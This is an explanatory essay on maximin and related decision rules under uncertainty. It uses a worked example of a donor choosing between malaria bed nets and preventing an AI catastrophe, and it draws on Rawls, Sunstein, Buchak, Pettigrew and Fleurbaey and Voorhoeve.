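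A related rule, minimax regret, deals better with states that the choice does not affect. An act's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best act there, and the chooser minimises the largest regret. Guard's largest regret is 35 years, in the safe state, and Nets' largest is 45, in the dangerous state, so the donor buys Guard. In the doomed state neither act causes any regret, and half a year of relief there would not change the choice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rule also favours treating Hansson's lake, and some of its supporters like that it gives weight to forgone benefits. For the same reason, it does not always put the worst case first. If the nets let Poor live to 75 instead of 60, Guard's largest regret rises to 50 and the donor buys Nets.

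### Restricting the rule to Rawls's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but limits when to use it. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he applies Rawls's three conditions to environmental policy. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) recounts Gardiner's opening example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B looks sensible because you give up at most $100 and avoid being shot.

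Gardiner therefore supports maximin when Rawls's conditions hold, which means that probabilities are unreliable, decision-makers care little about further gains, and the alternatives are unacceptable. He adds that the outcomes must be "realistic", which excludes the vacuum phase transition. But Sunstein observes that anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic already knows something about its probability.

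Gardiner thinks that climate change meets the conditions, and that people who disagree about climate precautions mostly disagree about whether it meets them. Others doubt that his principle captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better, and that no single scale ranks them from weak to strong.

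Sunstein worries that the restricted rule is trivial, because people hardly need a theory to know that they should remove a possible catastrophe when they can do so by giving up almost nothing. Real precautions usually involve sacrificing something that people care about. Sunstein doubts that climate change meets Gardiner's conditions, because cutting emissions as fast as maximin requires would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Removing the worst cases associated with AI would likewise mean giving up large gains in money, health and safety.

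Sunstein's view of maximin has changed. *Laws of Fear* (2005) calls it "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present". *Maximin* (2020) calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but allows several exceptions, including cases in which regulators cannot assign probabilities. By 2024 he had settled on a comparison that does not need probabilities. He argues that maximin makes most sense when the worst case is very much worse under one option than under the other, and the chooser's loss from avoiding it is not very large. This is a reasonable way to use the rule, but it takes gains into account, which plain maximin does not.

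### Whether the choice between AI and poverty meets the conditions

Probabilities may be available for such outcomes. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Bostrom reports an informal poll of experts on global catastrophic risks, published in 2008, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. He calls such figures inevitably subjective, but argues that an uncertain danger can still have a probability, in the sense of how confident a reasonable person should be given the evidence. For example, if you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it turns out to be empty.

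Sunstein is more doubtful, and sees no good basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Some economists reply that people's choices always reveal subjective probabilities. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strange noises also imply probabilities, and nobody would treat those as knowledge. He also rejects the old complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because the complaint presupposes probabilities that the chooser may not have. Still, he thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that the evidence more often supports a range, such as 1% to 5%, but no particular figure within it.

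A donor may need only a range for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a programme is certain to stop a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and costs as much as saving a million people from malaria. The programme saves more lives on average if the chance of catastrophe is above one in 8,000. Hubinger's estimate would still be far above that if it were a hundred times smaller. The donor doesn't need maximin to choose the programme, and would make the same choice whether the risk was 1% or 20%.

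It is harder to know how much the programme achieves. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, while malaria prevention saves a million. Maximin doesn't help here because, under maximin, reducing a risk counts only if the risk is eliminated. So the probability condition holds in part for AI, but the most important uncertainty for a donor is what the money would change.

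*Is the guaranteeable level satisfactory?* Rawls's parties can accept forgoing further gains because the minimum they secure includes equal liberties and a decent income. In the original two-state table, Guard secures a total of 105 years, 80 for Rich and 25 for Poor. Rich might well care little about doing better, but Poor would gain 35 years from the nets in the safe state and could hardly be indifferent to that gain.

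Outside the example, many extremely poor people would stay destitute if donors moved their money from poverty relief to AI safety. Rawls's parties would not accept the minimum that this "secures" for the poor. A comfortable donor can't meet the condition by consulting their own preferences, because other people would forgo the gains. And if a programme only reduces the risk, extinction is still the worst possible outcome, so even Rich isn't guaranteed 80 years.

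According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred (2013) reads the condition differently, as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. A donor could say this about extinction and still admit that Poor cares a great deal about 35 years of life. But the donor would then need an argument that extinction is that bad, and Rawls's conditions don't supply one.

*Are the rejected alternatives intolerable?* Extinction is plainly intolerable. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that alarm among leading AI experts meets the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" at which the precautionary principle in international law applies. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of that principle, written for environmental threats, is much weaker than maximin. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so governments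 can still weigh costs.

Rawls never discussed existential risk, but Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties in his original position would be greatly concerned about it. The parties must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and no generation would want its predecessors to have endangered its existence. Porter and Gibbons use this to question whether justice requires democracy, because they doubt that democracies always minimise such risks. However, they do not give existential risk absolute priority, because they treat it as one of many things the parties must weigh.

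Dying of malaria at 25 is hardly tolerable either. Gardiner's example compares the risk of a bullet with the risk of a slap on the wrist, whereas both of the donor's options leave somebody with an outcome that nobody should have to accept. Rawls's conditions fit better if the money would otherwise go on luxuries. A wealthy person who gives up a second holiday to fund AI safety loses little that matters and may help to prevent something terrible. The conditions give this person a good reason to fund AI safety, but they don't support diverting money from bed nets to do so.

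### The price of ignoring gains

In Rawls's example, one act yields either 0 or *n* and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin favours the second act whatever the value of *n*, which shows how much a donor could lose by following the rule when these conditions do not hold.

| Act | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| First act | 0 | *n* |
| Second act | 1/*n* | 1 |

Suppose the units are millions of years of life and *n* is 1,000. The first act gives nothing in the bad state and a billion years in the good one. The second gives 1,000 years in the bad state, roughly 14 lifetimes, and a million years in the good one. A maximin donor chooses the second act, giving up 999 million years in the good state to secure 1,000 years in the bad one. On average, the first act does better unless the chance of the good state is below about one in a million.

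The numbers are extreme, but donors don't have the just institutions that Rawls relied on to rule such cases out. They may have to choose between funding a speculative project that slightly improves a terrible outcome and one that reliably saves many lives.

To show how the losses from maximin could build up, Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes whose probabilities it cannot estimate, and just as many lesser dangers whose probabilities it knows, some as high as 90%. It can remove any danger, but each removal is expensive. If it follows maximin, it spends heavily on the possible catastrophes, and removing even one may leave it no money for the dangers that are almost certain to strike. Sunstein thinks following the rule could leave such a society in real poverty. For people who are already poor, being made poorer for the sake of safety is one of the bad outcomes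 that precaution should prevent.

### Extra weight on bad states

A cautious donor can avoid both the tie and the neglect of gains by giving bad outcomes extra weight instead of all the weight. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, recommends this for climate policy. In her simple model, a precautionary policy and an industrious one are equally bad if disaster comes. The precautionary policy makes disaster less likely but has a worse outcome if disaster never comes. Maximin ranks the two policies equally, while her theory can rank one above the other because it uses the probabilities. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this kind of caution about risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

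Suppose Guard only reduces the chance of catastrophe to 12%, compared with 50% under Nets. Catastrophe leaves a total of 60 years under either act. Otherwise, the total is 140 years under Nets and 105 under Guard. Nets has the slightly better average, 100 years against 99.6. But if the donor squares the chance of avoiding catastrophe, as a cautious person might on Buchak's theory, Nets is worth 80 years and Guard about 94.8. So moderate caution can support prevention even though neither act rules out the worst outcome.

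This depends on extinction being the worst outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers what happens if some futures are worse. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. He compares doing nothing, giving to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, and giving to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. He measures each future by its total happiness minus its total suffering, in units of one year of life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness.

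| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. Someone who maximises expected value gives to the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

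Pettigrew then makes the donor moderately cautious, using Buchak's theory with an exponent of about 1.5 instead of 2. A birdwatcher this cautious would rather see 72 new species for certain than have an 80% chance of seeing 100. The weight on the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the long miserable future rises to about one in 7 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one, but now has nearly five times the weight. Since preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, the cautious donor does better to support the Quiet End Foundation.

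The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the long miserable future had a probability of one in 100 million, a donor with the same exponent would again choose the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reason to reject the longtermist's values, and he takes no side on that. But he does show that caution about bad futures is not automatically a reason to prevent extinction. Under outcome maximin, the three options in his model tie because they share the long miserable future as their worst outcome, and an act that made extinction certain would beat them all.

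Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a donor who fears a long miserable future should work on making it less likely, not on ending humanity. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a mediocre or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction. They add that people will not die out voluntarily, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would need something like war, engineered diseases or runaway climate change, which could leave survivors in the misery the donor wanted to prevent.

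This is a strong answer to the case for hastening extinction, but it does not restore the simple case for preventing it. A programme that keeps humanity alive without improving its prospects makes long miserable futures more likely, along with happy ones. A cautious donor would have more reason to fund AI safety work that also guards against permanent oppression than work aimed only at survival. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty as examples of threats to tackle directly.

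## Identifying the worst-off person

To apply the maximin equity criterion, a donor needs to know who is worst off. This was easy in the two-person example, because Poor had the shorter life under either act and in every state. Among eight billion people, the answer depends on whether the donor looks for an individual or a group, what the donor measures, and whether the donor considers how people are doing now or how their whole lives go.

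### One person or a representative group

Rawls treats the worst off as a group. In section 16 of *A Theory of Justice*, he notes that social positions can be subdivided indefinitely, into farmers, dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on, and that nobody could weigh the claims of every one. For most purposes he considers only equal citizenship, which everyone holds, and a person's place in the distribution of income and wealth. The least advantaged are roughly those least favored by their family and class origins, their natural abilities and their luck through life.

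Rawls suggests two ways to define the worst-off group. One is to pick a social position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and count everyone with about the same income and wealth as people in that position, or less. The other is to count everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. If unskilled workers earn 18,000 a year and the median is 30,000, someone earning 17,000 is in the group under the first test but not the second. Rawls admits that any such line is "somewhat ad hoc".

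The definition that Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, settled on is simpler. Where everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations. The phrase does not name particular people. It refers to whoever is at the bottom under a given arrangement, as an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit brings out. It imagines three possible constitutions for India in 1800, with these shares of primary goods:

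| Constitution | Indians | British | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Third | 115 | 140 | 115 |

The difference principle selects the third arrangement, although the Indians, who are worst off under it, would have had 120 under the second. Rawls accepts that the people at the bottom under the chosen arrangement might have done better under another. He thinks the example is unrealistic for a just society, but donors often face similar cases because different gifts leave different people worst off.

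The choice of group also matters when people face risks. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* discusses giving priority to people with the lowest chances of survival, and uses a vaccination case to show that who these people are depends on the group used to calculate their chances. Suppose 1% of the old will catch a disease and 10% of those infected will die, while 50% of the young will catch it and 1% of those infected will die. The young as a whole have a higher risk of death than the old (0.5% against 0.1%), but among people who will catch the disease, the old have the higher risk (10% against 1%).

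### Primary goods or welfare

Suppose two labourers have the same rights and income, but one has severe migraines every week. They are equally well off in primary goods, but the one with migraines is worse off in welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. That labourer may even have lower welfare than a healthy person on half the income.

Rawls considers adding physical pain to the index of primary goods and advises against it, because citizens need a measure they can all check from readily available information. He is more willing to add leisure, because otherwise people who live on welfare and "surf all day off Malibu" might count as the least advantaged. He would treat the surfers' eight extra hours of leisure as equivalent to the primary goods of the worst-off people who work a standard day.

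Primary goods also make the comparisons easier. Once the bottom group is known, one only has to judge whether its members do better or worse under each arrangement, not by how much. These are good reasons for citizens who must agree on a constitution, but they matter less to a donor, who can choose a charity without anyone else's agreement. A donor who worries about malaria also cares mostly about fever, convulsions and death, and only partly about lost earnings. So a donor has reason to measure welfare, even though the comparisons will be less certain.

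### Position now or over a complete life

A medical student living on loans may consume less than a labourer, but that is a poor reason to design a society's institutions around the student. Rawls measures expectations over a complete life, so he does not count the student as worse off. Philosophers of health care disagree about whether to consider complete lives when judging which patients are worse off.

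A complete-life measure can seem harsh. Someone who has had 70 happy years and is now in agony may have a much better life overall than a healthy 30-year-old with a miserable childhood, yet most people would help the one in agony first. *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability* describes a deeper objection that Parfit raised in his early work. If a person is really a series of successive selves, the patient's happy youth belonged, in a sense, to someone else and cannot compensate for the present pain. Herlitz (2018) argues in *Health, priority to the worse off, and time* that how well people will fare from now on also matters, not only how well their complete lives go.

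Looking only at the present and future also has odd results. Proportional shortfall, a measure used in health care, is the fraction of remaining healthy life that a patient will lose without treatment. A five-year-old who would die at 10 without treatment but live to 80 with it loses 70 of 75 remaining years, or 93%. A 75-year-old who would die in six months without treatment but live to 85 with it loses 9.5 of 10 remaining years, or 95%, so proportional shortfall ranks the older patient as worse off. *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs* compares this measure with a count of healthy years over the whole life, which would rank the child as worse off.

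That count uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. Counting QALYs does not always favour the young. *Healthcare Priorities* compares someone who averages 0.95 QALYs a year with someone who averages 0.6. By age 57, the healthier person has had more QALYs than the other will have had by 90. A sick 60-year-old may therefore have fewer QALYs over a whole life than a healthy 40-year-old has already had. But this hardly affects a newborn who dies within days, whose total is close to zero at any level of health.

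### Early death and grave illness

Rawls assumes that all citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He allows for ordinary illness. Two labourers can have the same expectations, including the same guaranteed health care, even if one later falls ill and needs far more treatment. He also gives great urgency to treatment that lets people return to normal life. But his assumption excludes people who die in infancy and people who are too ill to cooperate at any age. Rawls writes that we plainly have duties to all human beings, "however severely handicapped", but leaves open how much weight those duties have against other claims.

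Rawls made this assumption because he thought that the first problem of justice concerns people who take part in society every day, and that hard cases could distract us by making us think of "persons distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety". A donor choosing between charities is thinking of such people, and so cannot make the same assumption.

Poor adults as a class are probably not the worst off unless the donor measures resources. If the donor measures welfare over complete lives, the worst off are infants who die soon after birth, and probably those who die in pain most of all, because their lives contain suffering and almost nothing good to offset it. This is uncertain, because a child who suffers severely for several years before dying may have a worse life than an infant who suffers for an hour. If the donor measures welfare at this moment, the worst off are people in agony,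 whatever their age or income.

One could object that an infant has less to lose from death than an older child or an adult. *The badness of death and priorities in health* (Solberg and Gamlund, 2016) connects the choice of which lives to save with why death is bad. On the deprivation account, death is bad because it takes away the good life the person would otherwise have had, so a newborn's death is among the worst. On the time-relative interest account, the loss matters less if the person has only weak psychological links to that future, as a newborn does. Someone who holds this second view could value saving a newborn less than saving a ten-year-old. But the newborn's life would still have been very short and perhaps painful, so the objection is more about how much rescue would benefit the newborn than about who has had the worse life.

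The official poverty figures cover different candidates for the worst-off person. The World Bank estimates that 10.1% of the world's population, or 824 million people, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, and it projects 9.8%, or 811 million, for 2026. The 2024 figure is 22.5 million lower than the one it published six months earlier, mainly because of a new survey in South Asia, so the estimates are not exact.

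The World Health Organization (WHO) and other UN bodies estimate that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them as newborns. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), complications of premature birth caused 36% of the newborn deaths and complications during labour and delivery caused another 21%. Malaria was the leading cause of death after the first month, accounting for 17% of those deaths.

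WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports 610,000 malaria deaths at all ages in 2024. About 579,000 of these were in WHO's African Region. WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025) reports that children under five accounted for 75% of the deaths in that region, or roughly 434,000.

| Candidates for worst off | Latest figure | Measure that puts them near the bottom |
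|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | 824 million in 2024 | Consumption now |
| Children who die before five | 4.9 million in 2024 | Length of the whole life |
| Newborns who die | 2.3 million in 2024 | Length of the whole life, more strictly applied |
| People who die of malaria | 610,000 in 2024 | Suffering while ill and, for most of them, length of life |

None of these figures measures pain, so they don't show how many infants have the worst lives. The groups overlap, since poor families lose more children and sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 58% of deaths among children under five, but they need different help. Bed nets do little directly for a baby born ten weeks early, who needs skilled care at birth, and a cash grant may arrive too late for that baby or for a child who needs a bed net.

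### From just institutions to a gift of bed nets

The difference principle applies to institutions, so a donor who has identified the worst-off people still cannot use it directly to choose a donation. Rawls thinks it is a mistake to ask whether each separate transaction is just. For example, if free trade benefits the least advantaged, losses to workers in one industry do not make it unjust, though society may need to soften the effects.

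Rawls describes a case much like the donor's and treats it differently. When a fixed stock of goods must be divided among particular people with known needs, who did not cooperate to produce it, he writes that it is natural to share the goods by need, or even to aim for the greatest total satisfaction. A donor with $10,000 and a list of charities is close to this position. Someone could reply that the donor and the recipients do cooperate, through trade, and that the donor's wealth partly comes from a world economy with unjust rules. That may be right, but it supports reforming the rules at least as much as buying nets.

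To justify donating to bed nets, the donor has to add several claims. The first is that people in other countries count. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls declined to extend the difference principle across borders and proposed a more limited duty to help struggling societies build decent institutions. The donor also needs a principle for individuals, because a rule for designing tax systems does not cover how people should spend their own money. The donor could hold that when institutions fail the worst off, private people should do some of what just institutions would have done, or could adopt the maximin equity criterion as a rule for giving. The donor then needs a measure that counts illness and death, which the index of primary goods mostly leaves out. The last claim is factual, that nets do more for the worst off than anything else the money could buy, including campaigns for better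 health systems.

The factual claim is doubtful if "worst off" means the infants with the worst lives, because nets would not help most of them. It is more plausible if "worst off" means a broad group, such as all children likely to die young.

*A Theory of Justice* also offers a simpler reason for the same donation. Rawls says individuals have a duty of mutual aid, which requires them to help someone in need or danger when the risk or loss to themselves is not excessive. This duty gives a comfortable person good reason to pay a modest sum to protect children from malaria. The donor does not have to identify the worst-off person, but is no longer applying maximin, because the duty gives the worst off no absolute priority.

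### People who can barely be helped

If the donor does adopt strict maximin, the worst-off person may be someone whom money can help very little. For example, there might be three people in need. Infant will die within weeks whatever the donor does, Child will die at three without a bed net, and Adult is poor. The donor can pay for either comfort care for Infant, a net for Child, or cash for Adult. The numbers are quality-adjusted life years, on a scale extended so that time in severe pain counts as negative.

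| Person | No gift | Comfort care | Net | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Child | 3 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Adult | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50 |

Maximin ranks comfort care, which raises the minimum by 0.05, above a net that would give Child another 57 years of life. The ranking would be the same if the net saved a thousand children. Relieving a dying infant's pain is worth paying for, and in practice it may be cheap, but it is hard to accept that no benefit to anyone else, however large, could outweigh it.

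Suppose instead that nothing can be done for Infant. The lowest number is then −0.10 whatever the donor does, so maximin ranks giving a net, giving cash and keeping the money equally, just as outcome maximin ranked the options equally when a catastrophe was unavoidable. Such ties are likely, because 2.3 million newborns die each year, including some whom no medicine could save.

Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the net, because the next-worst position is 45 under the net and 3 under cash. But, as with states of the world, this works only when the tie is exact. If comfort care helps Infant even slightly, leximin also selects comfort care, so it solves the problem only when the worst-off person cannot be helped at all.

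Averaging over a group works better here. The average for the two worst-off people under each gift, whoever they are, is 1.45 with no gift or with cash, 1.475 with comfort care and 22.45 with the net, under which Infant and Adult are the bottom two. The net is easily the best gift by this measure. Rawls relies on something similar when he limits spending on health. He argues that society should provide care for the least advantaged until more care would lower their expectations as a group, since they also need schools, wages and pensions. A rule based only on the sickest individual would set no such limit.

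A group average can mislead if people leave the group as they become better off. The World Bank reports that average consumption among the extremely poor rose only from $1.80 a day in 1990 to $1.95 in 2026. Over the same period, the number of extremely poor people fell by about 1.5 billion. Anyone who crosses the $3.00 line drops out of the average, so lifting people from $2.90 to $3.10 would lower it. Tracking a fixed share of the population, such as the poorest tenth, avoids this problem. In 1990 more than two-fifths of humanity lived below the line, so the poorest tenth must have consumed less than $1.80 on average. In 2026 the extremely poor are roughly the poorest tenth, and they average $1.95. The poorest tenth have therefore gained more than the change from $1.80 to $1.95 suggests.

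The donor then has to decide how many people to include in the worst-off group. If it includes only one person, the rule is strict maximin and the donor funds comfort care, but if it includes all three, the donor chooses the option with the largest total. The idea of helping the worst off doesn't determine a size in between, and Rawls's suggestions, the unskilled worker's income or half the median, suit a tax system better than a choice between hospitals and nets.

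Another option is to count both need and benefit. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* distinguishes helping those who would be worst off without treatment from doing the most good, and notes that both principles can have weight without either overriding the other. Prioritarianism combines them in this way. In the example, a prioritarian would choose comfort care over the net only if each unit of benefit to Infant counted more than 1,140 times as much as an average unit of benefit to Child.

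## Taking the minimum before or after the risk is resolved

"Make the worst-off person as well off as possible" is an incomplete instruction when nobody knows who the worst-off person will be. In the two-person example it was always Poor, but many risks threaten a large group and harm only a few of its members. A donor can then focus on the person with the worst prospects now, by averaging each person's outcomes over the states and then taking the minimum over persons. Or the donor can focus on whoever ends up worst off in each state, by taking the minimum over persons first and then averaging over the states. The donor may give the money to different causes depending on which order they use.

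Suppose a village has 1,000 five-year-olds. Without bed nets, malaria will kill one of them this year, but nobody knows which one. The other 999 will live to 60 unless an AI catastrophe, which has probability *p*, kills all 1,000 this year. The donor can buy either Nets, which save the one child from malaria, or Guard, which is certain to prevent the catastrophe. These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real risks or costs. A state of the world here specifies whether the catastrophe comes and which child malaria threatens.

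### Four ways to take the minimum

Let *x*(*a*, *i*, *s*) be the age to which person *i* lives in state *s* if the donor chooses act *a*, and let π(*s*) be the probability of that state. The donor could rank acts by any of four numbers:

- the worst state's total, minₛ Σᵢ *x*(*a*, *i*, *s*), which is outcome maximin applied to total years;
- the lowest expected position of any person, minᵢ Σₛ π(*s*) *x*(*a*, *i*, *s*), which is the ex ante rule;
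- the expected position of whoever ends up lowest, Σₛ π(*s*) minᵢ *x*(*a*, *i*, *s*), which is the ex post rule;
- the lowest position of anyone in any state, minᵢ,ₛ *x*(*a*, *i*, *s*), or the overall minimum.

| Rule | Nets | Guard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst state's total | 5,000 | 59,945 | Guard |
| Ex ante | 60 − 55*p* | 59.945 | Guard if *p* is above 1 in 1,000 |
| Ex post | 60 − 55*p* | 5 | Nets for every *p* below 1 |
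| Overall minimum | 5 | 5 | Tie |

Under Guard, each child has a 999 in 1,000 chance of living to 60 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at 5, so each has an expected lifespan of 59.945 years. Under Nets, each child lives to 60 unless the catastrophe comes, so the expected lifespan is 60 − 55*p*. Guard therefore gives every child a longer expected lifespan once *p* exceeds 0.001. Because all the children have the same prospects, the lowest expectation is also the average, and a donor who maximised the expected total, with no special concern for the worst off, would switch to Guard at the same point.

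The ex post rule gives a very different answer because under Guard one child dies at age 5 in every state, whereas under Nets a child dies at 5 only if the catastrophe comes. When *p* is 10%, Nets score 54.5 and Guard scores 5, although on average 100 children die under Nets and one dies under Guard. When *p* is 99%, Nets still score higher, by 5.55 to 5, even though on average 990 children die under Nets and one dies under Guard.

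The overall minimum ranks the two acts equally, since under either act a child dies at 5 in some state. Leximin would break the tie in favour of Guard, because under Guard the child dies at 5 in far fewer combinations of child and state, but that count depends on how finely the donor divides the states. Mongin and Pivato consider the overall minimum too crude for a society that can attach probabilities to its risks.

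Their own example makes the ex post rule look more reasonable. One person's income is −1 in a bad state and 4 in a good one, while another person's is 2.5 in both. Insurance would change the first person's income to 1 in the bad state and 3 in the good one, and the second person's to 2 in both. If the bad state has a probability of 30%, the lowest expected income is 2.5 without insurance and 2 with it, so the ex ante rule rejects the insurance. The expected lowest income is 1.45 without insurance and 1.7 with it, so the ex post rule accepts it. Many people who care about equality would want the insurance. The two rules disagree whenever the bad state's probability is between 20% and 40%.

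### What a guardian would want for each child

If *p* were 10% and each child in the village had a guardian who cared about nobody else, all 1,000 guardians would choose Guard, because it gives their child an expected 59.945 years rather than 54.5. The ex post rule would still reject Guard for the sake of the child who would end up worst off, even though that child's guardian also wanted it.

The principle behind this complaint is ex ante Pareto, which requires choosing an option if it gives everybody a higher expected utility than every other option. It appeals to contractualists, who hold that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person affected. They compare individual complaints one at a time and do not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. Johann Frick defended an ex ante version of the view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism*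 (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main example before criticising it.

In that example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safe one 8. Someone acting for a single child would choose the risky vaccine. Frick argues that the same reasoning holds for each of the million, so one could tell even the parents of a child who died that the choice had been in that child's best interest. An ex post contractualist would choose the safe vaccine, because about 1,000 children will die under the risky one and their complaints are much stronger than a complaint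 about a paralysed leg.

Another argument for judging ex ante is about fairness. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe a case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to one of them outright or toss a coin. Either way, one citizen ends up with the good and the other with nothing, so a rule based only on final distributions ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance. The ex ante rule also ranks the toss higher, because the lowest expectation is a half with the toss and zero without it.

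Critics answer that the ex ante rule seems to require another toss as soon as the coin has landed, because one citizen's chance is then zero. Epstein and Segal argue that a government can avoid this by taking past chances into account, since somebody who has already had a fair chance is not owed another.

In the village, the fairness argument slightly favours Guard. If the donor buys Guard, one child will die of malaria, but the donor has not singled anyone out, and every child has the same 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving.

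### The child who is certain to lose

The case against ex ante Pareto starts from the fact that people live with actual outcomes, not expected ones. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger called Teresa can give them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 each on a scale where full sight is 1. The second leaves one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get either result. This gamble has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so both children's guardians would choose it.

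Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should refuse. They assume that if she knew which child would lose, she would rightly prefer 0.8 for both, because the gain to the worse-off child would matter more than the small loss in total. She doesn't know which child will lose, but she knows that one will, and that she would make the same choice whichever it was. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and it would be irrational to choose otherwise. The guardians' agreement carries little weight because it depends on their ignorance. A guardian who knew that Bill would lose would object on his behalf.

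Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, about whether to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and advised against routine screening. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for a patient should not recommend something that is bad for her on average. But they think public officials also have a duty to the women who will end up worst off, and that a small expected gain for everybody isn't enough to determine what officials should do.

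In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a larger-scale example, a change in the climate that will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. If each region starts at 3 and has an even chance of ending up at 5 or 1, everyone's expectation is still 3, so the ex ante rule counts the change as harmless. Yet one region is certain to end up at 1, and the same rule would rank that outcome as worse than no change if we knew in advance which region it would be.

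Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if a fair chance matters in itself, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Being severely impaired after an even chance of full sight may be less unfair than being severely impaired with no chance of anything better. Teresa can count this difference and still decide as she would with full information. Fleurbaey (2009) left such fairness requirements for later research, and Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) took them up in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

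This is a good argument against gambling with Adam's and Bill's sight, but it does not apply to the village. If Teresa knew that no AI catastrophe was coming, she would buy Nets and save the child. If she knew one was coming, she would buy Guard, because one death is better than 1,000. She can't tell in advance which she would choose, so she can't use the principle of full information to decide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when a fully informed person would not always choose the same option, or when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together.

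The principle does support Nets if Teresa cares only about the minimum. When the catastrophe is coming, a child dies at 5 whichever act she chooses, so she is indifferent between them. When it isn't coming, she prefers Nets. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend their principle to cases like this and recommend the option that one could never regret, which here is Nets. But Teresa can reach that conclusion only if she is indifferent between one child dying and 1,000 dying. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not require anything so extreme. They say that Teresa need not think even the smallest gain to the worst off outweighs any gain in the total.

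### Learning which child is in danger

A different problem with the ex ante rule is that its choice can depend on whether we know who will die. Suppose a blood test reveals which child malaria will kill. That child now expects only 5 years under Guard, so the rule now chooses Nets for every *p* below 1, as the ex post rule does, even though the number of children at risk from each danger hasn't changed.

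More generally, let *q* be the highest risk of dying from malaria that any child faces without nets. That child expects 60 − 55*q* years under Guard and 60 − 55*p* under Nets, so the ex ante rule chooses Guard only when *p* is greater than *q*. If every child faces the same risk, *q* is 1 in 1,000. If the donor learns that the victim will be one of the 100 children who live beside a swamp, *q* rises to 1 in 100, and the rule no longer chooses Guard when the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%.

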